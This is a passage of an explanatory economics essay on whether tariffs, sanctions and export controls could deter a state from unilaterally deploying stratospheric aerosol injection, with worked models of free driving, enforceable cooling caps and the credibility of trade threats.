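# Trade Retaliation and Export Controls as Deterrents to the Unilateral Deployment of Risky Technologies

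## What is the problem of unilateral deployment, and which trade measures are used against it?

Unilateral deployment is the use of a technology by one state without the consent of others whom it affects. Most of the literature on it concerns solar geoengineering, which means deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. The main form is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another material about 20 kilometres up to form a thin haze of reflective particles. Volcanoes do this naturally. According to the Royal Society's November 2025 briefing, *Solar Radiation Modification*, the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put 10 to 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by 0.3 to 0.5°C at the peak. The particles fall out within a year or two, so a state that wanted lasting cooling would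 have to keep releasing more material.

A government whose farmers keep losing harvests to heat could do little for them by cutting its own emissions, because most emissions come from other countries and the climate responds slowly to any cut. A fleet of tanker aircraft spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could lower temperatures within months. But it would lower them everywhere, including in countries content with their current climate, and it could also thin the ozone layer and shift rainfall. Such damage to people outside the acting state is called external harm. Other governments might want to prevent it, and trade is the most readily available means short of war. They can threaten to restrict the deployer's exports, or they can withhold the goods it needs for deployment.

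### The free-driver problem

Climate policy has usually suffered from what economists call free riding, the opposite of unilateral deployment. Emissions cuts are a public good, so every country benefits whoever pays for them. Each country does best by letting others pay, and the world cuts too little. Barrett (2008), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, pointed out that using particles to block sunlight reverses these incentives, because a single country can offset its own emissions and everyone else's with one project.

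Barrett ranks countries by how much each would gain from geoengineering, where B₁ is the largest gain and C is the cost of the whole project. If B₁ exceeds C, some country will very probably deploy. It need not be the country with the most to gain, since any country whose gain exceeds C would rather pay for the project than go without it. If C exceeds B₁, no country will pay alone, but a group whose combined gains exceed C may still deploy together. Barrett concludes that getting somebody to act is easy and that the difficulty is governance, meaning who should decide whether anyone acts.

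All this depends on C being small. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) estimates it at about $18 billion a year for each degree Celsius of warming avoided. US defence spending in 2023 was $916 billion, about fifty times as much, according to Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*. Estimates differ, mostly with the scale of the programme and the material used. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs*, calculated an average of about $2.25 billion a year over the first 15 years, while the programme was still growing. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) estimates about $100 billion a year for a full-scale programme, assuming that making the particles accounts for most of the cost. The Royal Society, based on recent assessments, gives a figure of a few tens of billions a year per degree.

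Geoengineering is therefore "cheap" only for a large economy, since individuals and small states could not afford $18 billion a year per degree. It must also be cheap relative to the gain, and Barrett's own illustration shows this only at the lower of the two costs he cites. He took an estimate from 2000 that climate change would cost the United States $82 billion in present value, or about $2.5 billion a year. The United States would gain by acting alone if geoengineering cost $1 billion a year, but not if it cost $8 billion, his higher figure, or $18 billion. A government in the middle of a heat emergency would presumably put its losses far above that old estimate. But the condition B₁ > C does require a country that has an unusual amount at stake or is badly frightened.

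In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) analyzed what happens when such a country and others disagree about the right temperature. He called the result a free-driver problem, in which an action is so cheap that whoever wants the most of it sets the level for everyone.

In an invented example, three countries of equal population share a world that has warmed by 2.5°C. Northland wants no cooling, Midland wants 0.5°C and Southland wants 1.5°C. Midland sends up enough particles to cool the world by 0.5°C, and Southland then adds enough for another 1°C. Northland and Midland would now like some of the particles removed, but they have no good way to do it. The world gets 1.5°C of cooling, the highest of the three preferred levels.

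Weitzman measured the damage with a simple rule. For every degree of cooling beyond what it wanted, a country loses λ; for every degree short of what it wanted, it loses 1 − λ. He suggested, somewhat arbitrarily by his own account, a λ of 3/4, which makes overdoing geoengineering three times as bad as underdoing it. Applied to the three countries, the rule gives these losses:

| Cooling | Northland | Midland | Southland | Total |
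|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5°C | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 1.5°C | 1.125 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.875 |

If Southland acts alone, it picks the bottom row, which is the best for Southland but the worst for the three together. The ranking of the other two rows depends on λ. If λ were 0.6 instead of 0.75, Midland's half degree would give the lowest total, and Southland's choice would still be the worst. Southland's choice ranks last in this example, but Weitzman allowed that the free driver's excess may sometimes be better for the world than no cooling at all.

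The model assumes that other states cannot undo the cooling. Weitzman noted that if they could do so freely, the result would be a tug of war with no settled outcome. Barrett had already wondered about "geoengineering wars" in which states that gain from warming release something to trap heat. As a remedy, Weitzman proposed a world assembly in which any increase in cooling would need three quarters of the votes, though he thought the proposal almost surely naïve. It also includes an executive arm with power to penalise states that ignore the vote, which still leaves the question of what the penalties would be.

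SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, a 2024 article by Josh Horton, objects that the free-driver picture leaves out constraints on a real deployer, including other states' responses, which could range from economic sanctions to military strikes. The objection is fair, but it holds only if other states would actually respond in these ways and the harm would be enough to deter deployment.

### Punishment, denial and compellence

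Deterring a state means keeping it from starting. In deterrence by punishment, other states threaten to penalize the act afterward. For example, Northland and Midland might threaten to close their markets to Southland's goods if it launches its aircraft. Southland could still deploy, but the threat is meant to change its decision. In deterrence by denial, other states make the act hard to carry out or unlikely to succeed. They might refuse to sell Southland the engines, leaving it with no aircraft to launch. This limits Southland's ability to deploy, though a government that expects to fail may also decide not to try.

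Compellence, the attempt to make a state stop something it has begun, is generally harder than deterrence. By then the state has spent the money, its leaders have defended the policy in public, and everyone can see them give way. SAI adds a physical reason. Barrett observed that the climate would respond very rapidly if a programme stopped, so a country with reason to start has at least as much reason to continue. If the aerosols had masked the warming from twenty years of accumulating greenhouse gases, the states that forced Southland to ground its fleet would suffer that warming too, so they might not want their threat to succeed.

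Trade measures are therefore more likely to work if governments act early. A tariff announced before the first flight aims to deter a country from deploying the technology, while the same tariff imposed five years into the programme has to compel it to stop.

### Tariffs, bans, sanctions and controls

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. Governments can use it only to punish SAI, because it makes Southland's exporters sell less or accept lower prices but doesn't stop its aircraft from flying. They can raise a tariff gradually to fit the penalty to the offence, though their own consumers and firms pay part of the tariff.

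An import ban closes the market to a product, or to everything a country makes. Like a tariff, it is mainly a punishment, but it is heavier and harder to adjust, and it hurts the target only to the extent that the target cannot find other buyers. A ban does more only when people carry on a harmful activity in order to export what it produces, because banning those goods removes the reason for the activity. SAI produces nothing to export, so a ban cannot work against it in this way.

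Governments impose financial sanctions by freezing assets or forbidding their banks to deal with named people, companies or states. These sanctions mostly punish, but they can also deny a programme foreign supplies by stopping the agency in charge from paying for them. They have little effect on a programme that a large state runs with its own industry and currency.

Trade retaliation means tariffs, import bans or wider sanctions that states impose in response to another state's act. An export control is a legal ban or licence requirement on sending specified goods, software or knowledge abroad, which makes it the natural way to deny a state the means to deploy a technology. How well it works depends on whether the technology needs something scarce. Horton and colleagues point out that sulphur is cheap and sold around the world, but that the high-altitude tankers to carry it do not yet exist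 and only about ten states have the industry to build them.

Governments can also use an export control to punish. If Northland stops selling medical scanners to Southland because of Southland's aircraft, the measure works just as a tariff would, because the scanners have no bearing on the aircraft. Once a control is in force, governments can no longer threaten to impose it. It can then influence the target's choices only if the states behind it would lift it in exchange for something, and states that rely on denial usually don't want to lift it.

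Advanced AI is like geoengineering in that one state's use of it could harm people in other states. But most of the compute for AI (the processing power used to train and run it) comes from specialised chips made by a few companies, and these chips are far easier to deny to a state than sulphur is. The most capable AI systems are also very expensive to build, and their builders expect profit or military advantage from being ahead of rivals, whereas a state that cools the planet also cools it for its rivals.

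### What a deterrent needs

Any such deterrent requires detection, a loss larger than the gain, a believable threat, and assurance that restraint will be rewarded. Denial depends less on the last two than punishment does, because withholding an engine keeps an aircraft on the ground whatever its owner believes. Denial still requires detection, or smugglers will bring the engine in.

For SAI, detection looks like the easy condition to meet. Smith and Wagner estimated about 4,000 flights in the first year, rising by 4,000 each year, by airliner-sized aircraft from bases in several countries, and thought secrecy unlikely. Other states would have to monitor the airfields, because the haze itself would be harder to trace. *From Particles to Policy* notes that winds mix the material until nobody can tell who released it, unless the maker has built an identifying mark into the particles. A small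 release might go undetected, but it would hardly matter. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* (2024) describes a modified business jet, costing around $30 million, that could carry five tonnes of sulphur dioxide aloft, roughly a millionth of the amount needed for substantial cooling.

The loss must exceed what the deploying state would gain, which may be much less than the harm it would do. In the example above, Southland gains 0.375 by going from no cooling to 1.5°C, while the other two lose a total of 1.75, so a penalty that took slightly more than 0.375 from Southland would be enough. But a state that believes its survival is at stake may deploy despite penalties far larger than any damage it causes. SRM360 argues that a rational government would probably hold back, because sanctions would be immediate and fall on it alone, whereas the benefits of cooling would be slow,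 uncertain and shared with the whole world. That seems right for a government with time to think, but Weitzman had in mind one under so much domestic pressure that it cannot wait for emissions to fall.

A target may doubt even a large threatened penalty, because it knows that trade retaliation also costs the states that impose it. Horton's article proposes that governments agree on a joint response beforehand and announce it. The announcement would make the penalty clear but would not reduce the cost of imposing it.

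Assurance is the condition that is easiest to forget. If Southland expects the tariffs anyway, because of some other quarrel, it loses nothing by deploying. A simple inequality shows how the four conditions combine. Let G be the state's gain from deploying and L the loss that others threaten. Let d be the chance that they detect the deployment, c the chance that they then carry out the threat, and a the chance that they impose the loss even on a state that holds back. The state does better to hold back if

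(d × c − a) × L > G.

Suppose the gain is worth $10 billion and the threatened loss $30 billion, with a 90 per cent chance of detection and a 50 per cent chance that the threat is carried out. With full assurance (a = 0), the left side is $13.5 billion, which exceeds the gain, so the threat works. If the state sees a 20 per cent chance of facing the tariffs even if it does not deploy, the left side falls to $7.5 billion and the threat fails, even though its size and likelihood have not changed. L consists mostly of future trade, so its size also depends on how much weight the government gives to the future.

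## When does the threat of lost trade outweigh the gain from deploying?

Weitzman's free-driver model leaves out sanctions, so Northland and Midland put up with Southland's choice. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (2022) also points out this omission.

Northland cannot easily retaliate within climate policy. When a country cheats on a treaty to cut emissions, the others can at least threaten to burn more coal. But Northland already releases no particles, so it can't threaten to release fewer. To penalize Southland for overcooling, it has to use something else that Southland values, such as access to Northland's market. Economists call making cooperation on one issue conditional on conduct in another "issue linkage".

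### Free trade in exchange for restraint

*Solar Radiation Management and Trade* (Heyen, Fasoli and colleagues, 2026) models this exchange between two blocs of countries. The blocs interact repeatedly, and each chooses how much to cool the planet and what tariff to charge on the other's goods. Either bloc can cool the planet alone, so the free-driver problem can arise. But the blocs can link the two choices by keeping trade free unless one of them exceeds a cap on cooling, in which case the other retaliates with tariffs.

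Such a bargain is self-enforcing. Each bloc keeps to it without a world court because breaking it would leave that bloc worse off. Free trade between large economies already works somewhat like this. A large importer can gain a little from a tariff, because buying less pushes down the price of the goods it imports, but if both sides do this, both usually lose. Each therefore has a reason to raise tariffs today and a reason to hold back to protect future trade. Linkage makes that future trade depend on restraint in cooling as well.

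The enforceable cap is the lowest deployment limit that a state will respect under a given trade threat. In the model of Heyen and colleagues, it depends on how much the blocs differ in their preferences, how much they gain from trade, how patient they are, and how severe the punishment is.

The temptation to break the cap depends on how much the blocs' preferred temperatures differ. If both wanted the same temperature, neither would have a reason to overcool. Harding and Moreno-Cruz (2026) make a similar point about climate policy in general. In their theory, free driving results from differences in countries' preferences and in their exposure to each other's policies, rather than from geoengineering as a technology.

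A bloc can lose at most its gains from trade, and the severity of the punishment determines how much of them it loses. A small tariff leaves most of the gains in place, while an import ban removes many more of them. Patience also matters because the bloc gets the cooling before the punishment. Economists measure patience with the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's.

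Heyen and colleagues then calibrated the model by choosing numbers that resemble the real world, with one bloc representing a cooler, richer North and the other a hotter, poorer South. According to their abstract, the threat of retaliation can substantially reduce the incentive to overcool if the trade stakes are plausible and the blocs are patient enough, but it fails if the punishment is weak or the blocs are impatient. They describe the calibration as an illustration of the mechanism, so it is better evidence that the bargain is possible than of what any particular government would do.

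### How large a gain can a trade threat outweigh?

A much simpler calculation, not taken from their paper, gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose breaking the cap is worth B a year to Southland, starting at once. Northland retaliates a year later, and Southland then loses trade worth T a year for as long as it keeps deploying. Let d be Southland's discount factor (in the inequality at the end of the previous section, d stood for the chance of detection).

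The gains add up to B + dB + d²B and so on, or B/(1 − d). The losses start a year later and add up to dT/(1 − d). Restraint pays if the losses are at least as large as the gains, which reduces to

B ≤ dT.

If T is 2 per cent of GDP and d is 0.95, the threat outweighs any gain below 1.9 per cent of GDP. Northland only has to threaten a loss slightly larger than the gain, because both continue year after year and Southland escapes the penalty for just the first year.

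Patience makes little difference in this version. The limit is still 1.6 per cent when d is 0.8, which describes a government that cares much less about the future, and it is 1.98 per cent when d is 0.99.

Doubts about the threat matter more. If, as in the earlier example, there is a 50 per cent chance of retaliation and a 20 per cent chance of losing the trade despite holding back, the limit falls from 1.9 to 0.57 per cent.

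B should be the gain after paying for the programme. At $18 billion a year for each degree, 1.5°C of cooling would cost $27 billion a year. That is about 0.7 per cent of GDP for an economy of $4 trillion, so Southland would gain only if the cooling were worth more than that. Programme costs that look trivial beside world GDP or American military spending can still matter when added to a trade penalty of 1 or 2 per cent.

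Bjordal, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Economic Impacts and Emission Responses under Solar Radiation Modification*, found that most countries would gain economically from solar geoengineering, with low-income countries tending to gain most. A poor, hot country may therefore have a high B, which makes it hard to deter. If most countries gain, fewer will have an economic reason to punish the deployer. But a country can welcome some cooling and still object to the amount the deployer prefers.

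Their results also suggest that B may grow over time, because emissions were higher with solar geoengineering than without it, which would leave more warming for the particles to mask. Suppose B grows by 2 per cent a year as a share of GDP, while T stays at 2 per cent. With d at 0.95, the largest initial gain that the threat can outweigh falls from 1.9 to about 1.2 per cent, because Southland would also consider the larger gains to come.

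### What happens if Southland finds other customers?

So far, the trade loss has lasted as long as the cooling. In practice, Southland's exporters would look for other buyers, and some of its goods would reach Northland through third countries. Suppose this rerouting removes a share r of the remaining loss each year. The loss is T in the first year of retaliation, T(1 − r) in the next, T(1 − r)² in the one after, and so on. Restraint then pays only if

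B ≤ dT(1 − d)/(1 − d(1 − r)).

If T is 2 per cent of GDP, d is 0.95 and r is 0.2, the limit falls from 1.9 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. The initial penalty is the same, but by its tenth year the loss has shrunk from 2 per cent of GDP to less than 0.3 per cent, while the cooling is still worth as much as it was at the start.

This table shows the largest yearly gain, as a percentage of GDP, that a 2 per cent trade loss can outweigh:

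| Share of the loss that fades each year | d = 0.8 | d = 0.95 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.98 |
| 5% | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

A more patient government is slightly easier to deter in the top row but much harder to deter in the others. Patience usually helps cooperation in repeated games because a patient player cares more about future punishment, but this depends on the punishment lasting. A patient Southland also cares about the years after its exporters have found new customers, when it will have the cooling and most of its trade. Without discounting, a loss of 2 per cent of GDP that fades by a fifth each year adds up to only 10 per cent of one year's GDP, while the total gain from cooling has no such limit.

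A very impatient government is hard to deter too, because it gives little weight to anything that happens after the first year. The threat works best on a government in between. When the loss fades by a fifth each year, the best case for Northland is that Southland has a discount factor of about 0.69, and even then the threat outweighs a gain of at most 0.95 per cent. However patient or impatient Southland is, the limit cannot exceed T/(1 + √r)².

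However, rerouting is unlikely to remove the whole loss. New customers may be further away or pay less, which is presumably why Southland was not selling to them before. If half of the 2 per cent loss is permanent and the other half fades by a fifth each year, the limit is about 1.1 per cent with d at 0.95 and about 1.0 per cent with d at 0.99. The permanent half causes nearly all of the effect on the more patient government. To deter such a government, Northland would do better to close off alternative markets than to increase the first-year loss.

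A penalty that Southland expects to expire has much the same weakness, because the programme continues after the sanctions end. If Northland imposes the full 2 per cent loss for only ten years, the limit is about 0.8 per cent with d at 0.95 and 0.2 per cent with d at 0.99.

### How much does late retaliation weaken the threat?

Governments may take more than a year to respond because they have to detect the programme, agree on who is responsible and pass the necessary laws. The deploying government could also describe the first flights as research and expand them gradually. Northland might know about every flight and still spend years arguing over whether the programme had exceeded the cap.

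If retaliation starts k years after deployment, and the trade loss then lasts, restraint is the better choice when B ≤ dᵏT. With T at 2 per cent and d at 0.95, a three-year delay reduces the limit on B to 1.7 per cent, a five-year delay to 1.5 per cent and a ten-year delay to 1.2 per cent. A less patient government gives a late penalty much less weight, so with d at 0.8, a five-year delay reduces the limit to 0.7 per cent.

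Delay therefore weakens a threat moderately when the target government is patient, but seriously when it needs results before the next election. The frightened government Weitzman had in mind is closer to the second kind.

The effects of these weaknesses also multiply. Suppose that d is 0.95, retaliation takes three years, the loss then fades by a fifth each year, and Southland sees only a 50 per cent chance of retaliation. Each assumption is fairly ordinary, but together they remove about nine-tenths of the threat, so a threatened loss of 2 per cent of GDP can outweigh a gain of no more than about 0.2 per cent.

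### How low can the cap go?

A trade threat too weak to prevent deployment may still limit it. In the earlier example of three countries, Northland wants no cooling, Midland wants 0.5°C and Southland wants 1.5°C. If Southland loses 2 per cent of GDP a year for every degree by which cooling falls short of what it wants, it would gain 3 per cent by breaking a complete ban, but only 1 per cent by breaking a cap of 1°C. A threat that can outweigh a gain of up to 1.9 per cent cannot enforce the ban, but it can enforce a cap as low as 0.55°C, which is close to what Midland wants.

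The result depends on how Southland values each additional bit of cooling. The last few tenths of a degree may matter much less than the first. Suppose, then, that its loss grows with the square of the shortfall, but is still 3 per cent when there is no cooling at all. A shortfall half as large now costs a quarter as much. This makes the enforceable cap lower, as the table shows:

| Trade threat | Gain it can outweigh | Lowest cap if every degree is worth the same | Lowest cap if the last tenths are worth less |
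|---|---|---|---|
| Loss lasts, d = 0.95 | 1.9% of GDP | 0.55°C | 0.31°C |
| Loss fades by 20% a year, d = 0.95 | 0.4% of GDP | 1.30°C | 0.96°C |
| Loss fades by 20% a year, d = 0.99 | 0.1% of GDP | 1.45°C | 1.23°C |

Even the weakest threat in the table reduces Southland's cooling by more than a quarter of a degree if Southland places little value on the last few tenths of a degree. A trade threat can therefore help limit overcooling even when it is too weak to enforce a ban. Differences in preferences also matter. If Southland wanted 2°C of cooling instead of 1.5°C, and valued every degree equally, the lowest cap the strongest threat in the table could enforce would be 1.05°C.

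Northland could make things worse by insisting on a complete ban that it cannot enforce. Southland would then deploy anyway and accept the tariffs, and it would have no reason to stop at 0.55°C, because the penalty is the same at any level of cooling. Northland would end up with both a trade war and the full 1.5°C. Since Northland can only guess at Southland's gain, it would be safer to set the cap somewhat above the lowest level that its estimates support.

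A tariff that rises with each tenth of a degree above the cap would make a mistake less harmful, because if Southland went slightly over, it would still have something to lose by going further. The tariff would not lower the enforceable cap, because the loss at 1.5°C still has to outweigh the whole gain from going there.

Southland can also threaten to deploy alone. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) notes that countries with the most severe climate damage have the strongest incentive to deploy, and that a credible threat to act alone may lead others to coordinate deployment first. Northland might then accept half a degree of cooling to avoid 1.5°C. The cap would result from bargaining in which each side could hurt the other.

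### How much trade does a country have to lose?

The examples above all use a trade loss of 2 per cent of GDP. A standard formula in trade economics gives a rough way to judge whether that is realistic. In the simplest models, a country that lost all its foreign trade would lose this share of its real income:

1 − s^(1/e).

Here s is the share of the country's spending that goes on its own goods, and e measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods when prices change. Economists often take e to be about 5. The formula reflects that trade matters more to a country that imports a lot and cannot easily replace its imports.

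A large economy that spends 10 per cent of its money on imports would lose about 2.1 per cent of its income if all trade stopped, while a more open economy that spends 25 per cent would lose about 5.6 per cent. Retaliation would probably stop only part of this trade. If it halved imports, the loss would be about 1.1 per cent for the large economy and 3.0 per cent for the more open one.

On these figures, a 2 per cent loss is close to the most the large economy could suffer, while the more open one would lose that much if it lost about a third of its imports. This makes deterrence difficult, because the countries best able to afford a geoengineering programme are large, and large economies tend to depend less on trade. A smaller, open economy is easier to punish but less likely to be able to deploy.

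The formula probably understates the loss in some cases. It treats imports as a single finished product, but a factory may have to stop work for lack of one foreign component. Models that include many industries and the parts they buy from one another usually give considerably larger estimates of the loss. The formula also describes an economy that has finished adjusting, so it leaves out the bankruptcies and unemployment along the way. Those early losses would matter most to an impatient government. The long-run figure is the better guide to T for a patient government because, as in the rerouting example, the permanent part of the loss dominates its decision.

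The number of countries that take part affects both the initial loss and how quickly it fades. If only Northland closes its market, Southland can sell to Midland. Hagen and Schneider's *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* examines groups of countries that cooperate on climate policy and impose trade sanctions on outsiders. In one case, the sanctions improved cooperation only if the group was large enough before it introduced them. Hagen and Schneider concluded that both Europe and the United States would have to belong for the sanctions to succeed, and that the disruption to trade could cause substantial losses even if more countries joined. Their study was not about solar geoengineering, but market size matters there too, because a small coalition would leave Southland with plenty of other customers.

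### Can a tariff reduce geoengineering without a threat?

A harmed country might also raise tariffs simply because doing so is its best response. Eigruber (2017), in *Climate Engineering in an Interconnected World*, modelled this with two countries. One, like Southland, exports goods and can geoengineer the climate. The other, like Northland, imports those goods and dislikes the geoengineering.

Southland chooses its export price p and its amount of geoengineering g. Northland chooses a tariff τ. Northland's consumers buy a quantity 1 − p − τ, so they buy less if either the price or the tariff goes up. Production adds to a stock of pollution P, which warms the planet. Southland's payoff at each moment is

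p(1 − p − τ) − g²/2 − (α/2)(P − g)².

The first term is its export income. The second is the cost of geoengineering, which rises faster as the amount increases. The third is the damage from whatever pollution the geoengineering has not offset, where α measures how much Southland suffers from it. Northland's payoff is

½[(1 − p)² − τ²] − βg.

The part in brackets combines its consumers' gain from imports with the tariff revenue. The last term is the harm from Southland's geoengineering, where β measures how strongly Northland objects to it. Each country adds up its payoffs over an unlimited future, giving less weight to later years.

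The amount of geoengineering that maximizes Southland's payoff is αP/(1 + α). If α is 1, Southland offsets half of the pollution. The tariff does not appear in this expression, so raising it has no immediate effect on geoengineering. But a higher tariff raises the price that Northland's consumers pay, so they buy less and Southland produces less. The stock of pollution ends up smaller than it would have been, which gives Southland less reason to geoengineer.

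Northland therefore has an incentive to tax imports even if it has never threatened to do so. With α at 1, each extra unit of pollution leads Southland to add half a unit of geoengineering. If β is 0.02, this harms Northland by 0.01 a year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, and if the pollution never decays, the total future harm from one imported unit is worth 0.2 today. Leaving aside later changes in Southland's price, Northland's best tariff is also 0.2, compared with a price of 1 at which its consumers would stop buying. The tariff makes them pay for the harm from the geoengineering that their purchases will eventually cause.

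Eigruber also considered a version in which Northland has its own industry. If Northland doesn't mind geoengineering, it subsidises this industry and charges no tariff. As its objection grows, it cuts the subsidy and introduces a tariff. It does both because its own factories add to the same stock of pollution as Southland's.

The chain depends heavily on the assumption that these two countries produce all the pollution. Suppose instead that Southland produces 7 per cent of the world's emissions and that a fifth of those come from making goods for Northland. A tariff that halved this trade would reduce world emissions by 0.7 per cent, or by less if Southland sold some of the goods elsewhere. This would hardly change the warming that Southland wanted to offset, and the effect would be slow, like that of any other cut in emissions.

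Eigruber's tariff avoids one weakness of a trade threat, because Northland imposes it out of immediate self-interest. But for the same reason, it gives Southland little reward for restraint. Northland would start charging the tariff before the first flight, since imports bought today add to the pollution that Southland will later want to offset. Southland's promise not to fly would make no difference unless Northland believed it and removed the tariff. In the bargain Heyen and colleagues describe, Southland keeps free trade if it respects the cap and loses it otherwise, which deters it from exceeding the cap.

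## Would the threatening states carry out their threat, and would they hold together?

Suppose Southland starts its flights even though Northland has threatened to close its market. Closing the market would now cost Northland's importers and consumers money, and it might not stop any of the flights. Southland can foresee this, and if it expects Northland to back down, the threat gives it little reason to hold back.

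The calculations in the previous section mostly assumed that Northland would retaliate and continue to do so. But suppose a tariff war costs Southland 2 per cent of GDP a year and Northland 0.5 per cent. After a year, Southland offers to reduce its cooling from 1.5°C to 1.2°C if Northland drops the tariffs. Northland would get less cooling and cheaper imports, so it would probably accept. If Southland expects the tariffs to last only a year, then with a discount factor of 0.95 they would deter it only if its gain from cooling were just under 0.1 per cent of GDP a year or smaller. Permanent tariffs would deter it if the gain were anything below 1.9 per cent.

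Economists call a punishment renegotiation-proof if the two sides would not both want to cancel it when it came due. Finus and Furini, in *Global Climate Governance in the Light of Geoengineering*, rank this among the stricter standards of credibility. A weaker standard, subgame perfection, requires only that no state would want to abandon the punishment on its own. A tariff war can meet this weaker standard, because each side may keep its tariffs for as long as the other does, but it is not renegotiation-proof, because both would gain by stopping together.

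A punishment can pass the stricter test if the state imposing it profits from it. For example, Southland might have to return to the cap and keep its market open while Northland taxed Southland's exports for five years, after which free trade would resume. Northland would not want to end the tariff early, and Southland would accept it if the alternative was an endless trade war. But this only works if Northland can make money from a tariff.

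### Tariffs that benefit the country imposing them

Most trade sanctions hurt both sides. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) gives the example of European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would probably raise energy prices in Europe. But a large economy can gain from imposing a small tariff. In Nordhaus's model, an extra 1 per cent American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1 per cent and lowers Chinese income by 0.018 per cent. The importer's gain grows until the tariff reaches a rate called the optimal tariff, then shrinks.

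This kind of threat is credible but weak. Each percentage point of US tariff costs China 0.018 per cent of GDP, so the United States could not impose a loss close to 2 per cent without raising its tariff far above the rate that benefits its own economy. The loss grows if other countries join in, though perhaps not by enough. Nordhaus estimates that a 2 per cent tariff levied by every other region would cost the United States $10 billion a year, less than 0.1 per cent of its GDP.

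Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, used a more detailed trade model and found higher optimal rates, with a median of 17 per cent. They calculated that if every country taxed its trade with every other at the rate best for itself, consumption would fall by 1.6 per cent in Canada, but by only 0.3 per cent in India and the United States and 0.1 per cent in China. A single target would presumably lose more if its partners went on trading freely with one another. Even so, large economies seem, from these figures, to be the hardest to punish.

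A state could go beyond its optimal tariff without ending up worse off than before it imposed any tariffs. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour describe a policy in which it keeps raising the pressure until it has given up everything it gained from the earlier tariffs, which does the most damage to foreigners that it can do without a net loss. The target has more reason to doubt a threat of anything harsher, because carrying it out would leave the state worse off. If the target responds with its own tariffs, even the milder policy may leave the state worse off.

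### Automatic laws and reputation

Northland's government could try to commit itself in advance. Its legislature might pass a law under which tariffs start as soon as a named agency certifies that a foreign programme has exceeded the cap. Politicians who wanted to avoid a trade war would then have to vote to stop the tariffs, in public and probably during a crisis, whereas without the law they could simply do nothing.

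Nordhaus proposes a less automatic approach, in which "climate amendments" to national and international trade law would allow uniform tariffs on countries outside a climate treaty and forbid those countries to retaliate. This would remove a legal excuse for inaction but would not force anyone to act. Southland might also ignore the ban on retaliation, particularly if it had never agreed to the amendments.

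Even a fully automatic law leaves some discretion. The agency could classify the first flights as research, or the legislature could repeal the law once the tariffs started costing the country money. A law that prevented both would be more credible but also more dangerous, because Northland would be stuck in a pointless trade war if the cap turned out to be unenforceable.

Reputation gives Northland a reason to retaliate even when it has no hope of stopping Southland. If several other states could deploy, leaving one unpunished might encourage the rest. About ten states have the industry to build the aircraft, so Northland has some reason to protect its reputation. But retaliation would deter other governments only if they saw it as evidence of what Northland would do to them. They might instead conclude that Northland punished Southland because of an old quarrel, or that after one expensive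 trade war it would avoid another.

### Threats that hurt both sides

A heavier penalty is more frightening, but it is harder to believe if it also hurts the state imposing it. Finus and Furini studied this problem in a model of climate agreements where the threat is geoengineering, not tariffs. If a country leaves the agreement, the remaining members may stop making the emissions cuts that had kept geoengineering unattractive. Somebody then deploys it, and everyone else suffers the side effects, including the countries that stayed.

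Each country's payoff in the model is

bQ − cq²/2 + [(g − Q)/n − d(n − 1)/n] × z.

Here q is the country's own emissions cut and Q is the total for all n countries. The number z is 1 if geoengineering happens and 0 if it doesn't. Geoengineering is worth g − Q to the country that deploys it, so it stops being attractive once total cuts reach g. It does damage d to each of the others. Every country is equally likely to be the one that deploys, so the terms in brackets are averages.

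An example with invented numbers shows how the threat works. There are five countries, with b = 0.2, c = 1 and g = 6. If they make total cuts of 6 and avoid geoengineering, each gets a benefit of 1.2. Each can expect the same benefit if they make no cuts and geoengineering goes ahead, so only the costs differ. Sharing the cuts costs each country 0.72 if five take part, 1.125 if four do and 2 if three do. The side damage that each country can expect from geoengineering is h, which equals 0.8 × d.

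If h is below 0.72, all five countries would rather have geoengineering than the agreement, so the threat deters nobody. If h is between 0.72 and 1.125, the other four would rather accept the damage than pay 1.125 each to prevent it. The threat is therefore credible, and the agreement of five holds because a country that left would exchange a cost of 0.72 for a larger one. If h is above 1.125, the other four would pay to prevent the damage, so a country would leave because it could avoid both the cuts and the damage.

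An agreement of four could still survive in that case, as long as h stayed below 2, because three countries would not give up 2 each. This illustrates Finus and Furini's finding that larger agreements need the threatened damage to be smaller. They found the same two limits when countries interact repeatedly. Between those limits, greater damage allows less patient countries to stick to the agreement.

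By analogy, a trade penalty has to cost Southland more than it gains by deploying, without costing Northland more than it would pay to enforce the cap. Suppose Southland gains $40 billion a year by deploying, and each dollar it loses in trade costs Northland 40 cents. A penalty large enough to deter Southland would then cost Northland more than $16 billion a year. If Northland would pay up to $20 billion, any penalty between $40 billion and $50 billion should be both credible and large enough to deter. If it would pay only $15 billion, the largest credible penalty is $37.5 billion, which is too small to deter Southland.

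Trade threats have one advantage over the threat in Finus and Furini's model, where the same harm that deters a country from leaving also makes the others reluctant to carry out the threat. With tariffs, the cost of retaliating is separate from the harm that geoengineering does to Northland, and the greater that harm, the more Northland should be willing to pay to retaliate.

### The temptation to keep trading

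Losing one state's market will rarely be enough to deter Southland, so Northland needs partners. Each partner would benefit if the sanctions worked, but would also like to keep buying from Southland while the others abstained. As more states refuse Southland's goods, the goods get cheaper, so breaking the sanctions becomes more profitable.

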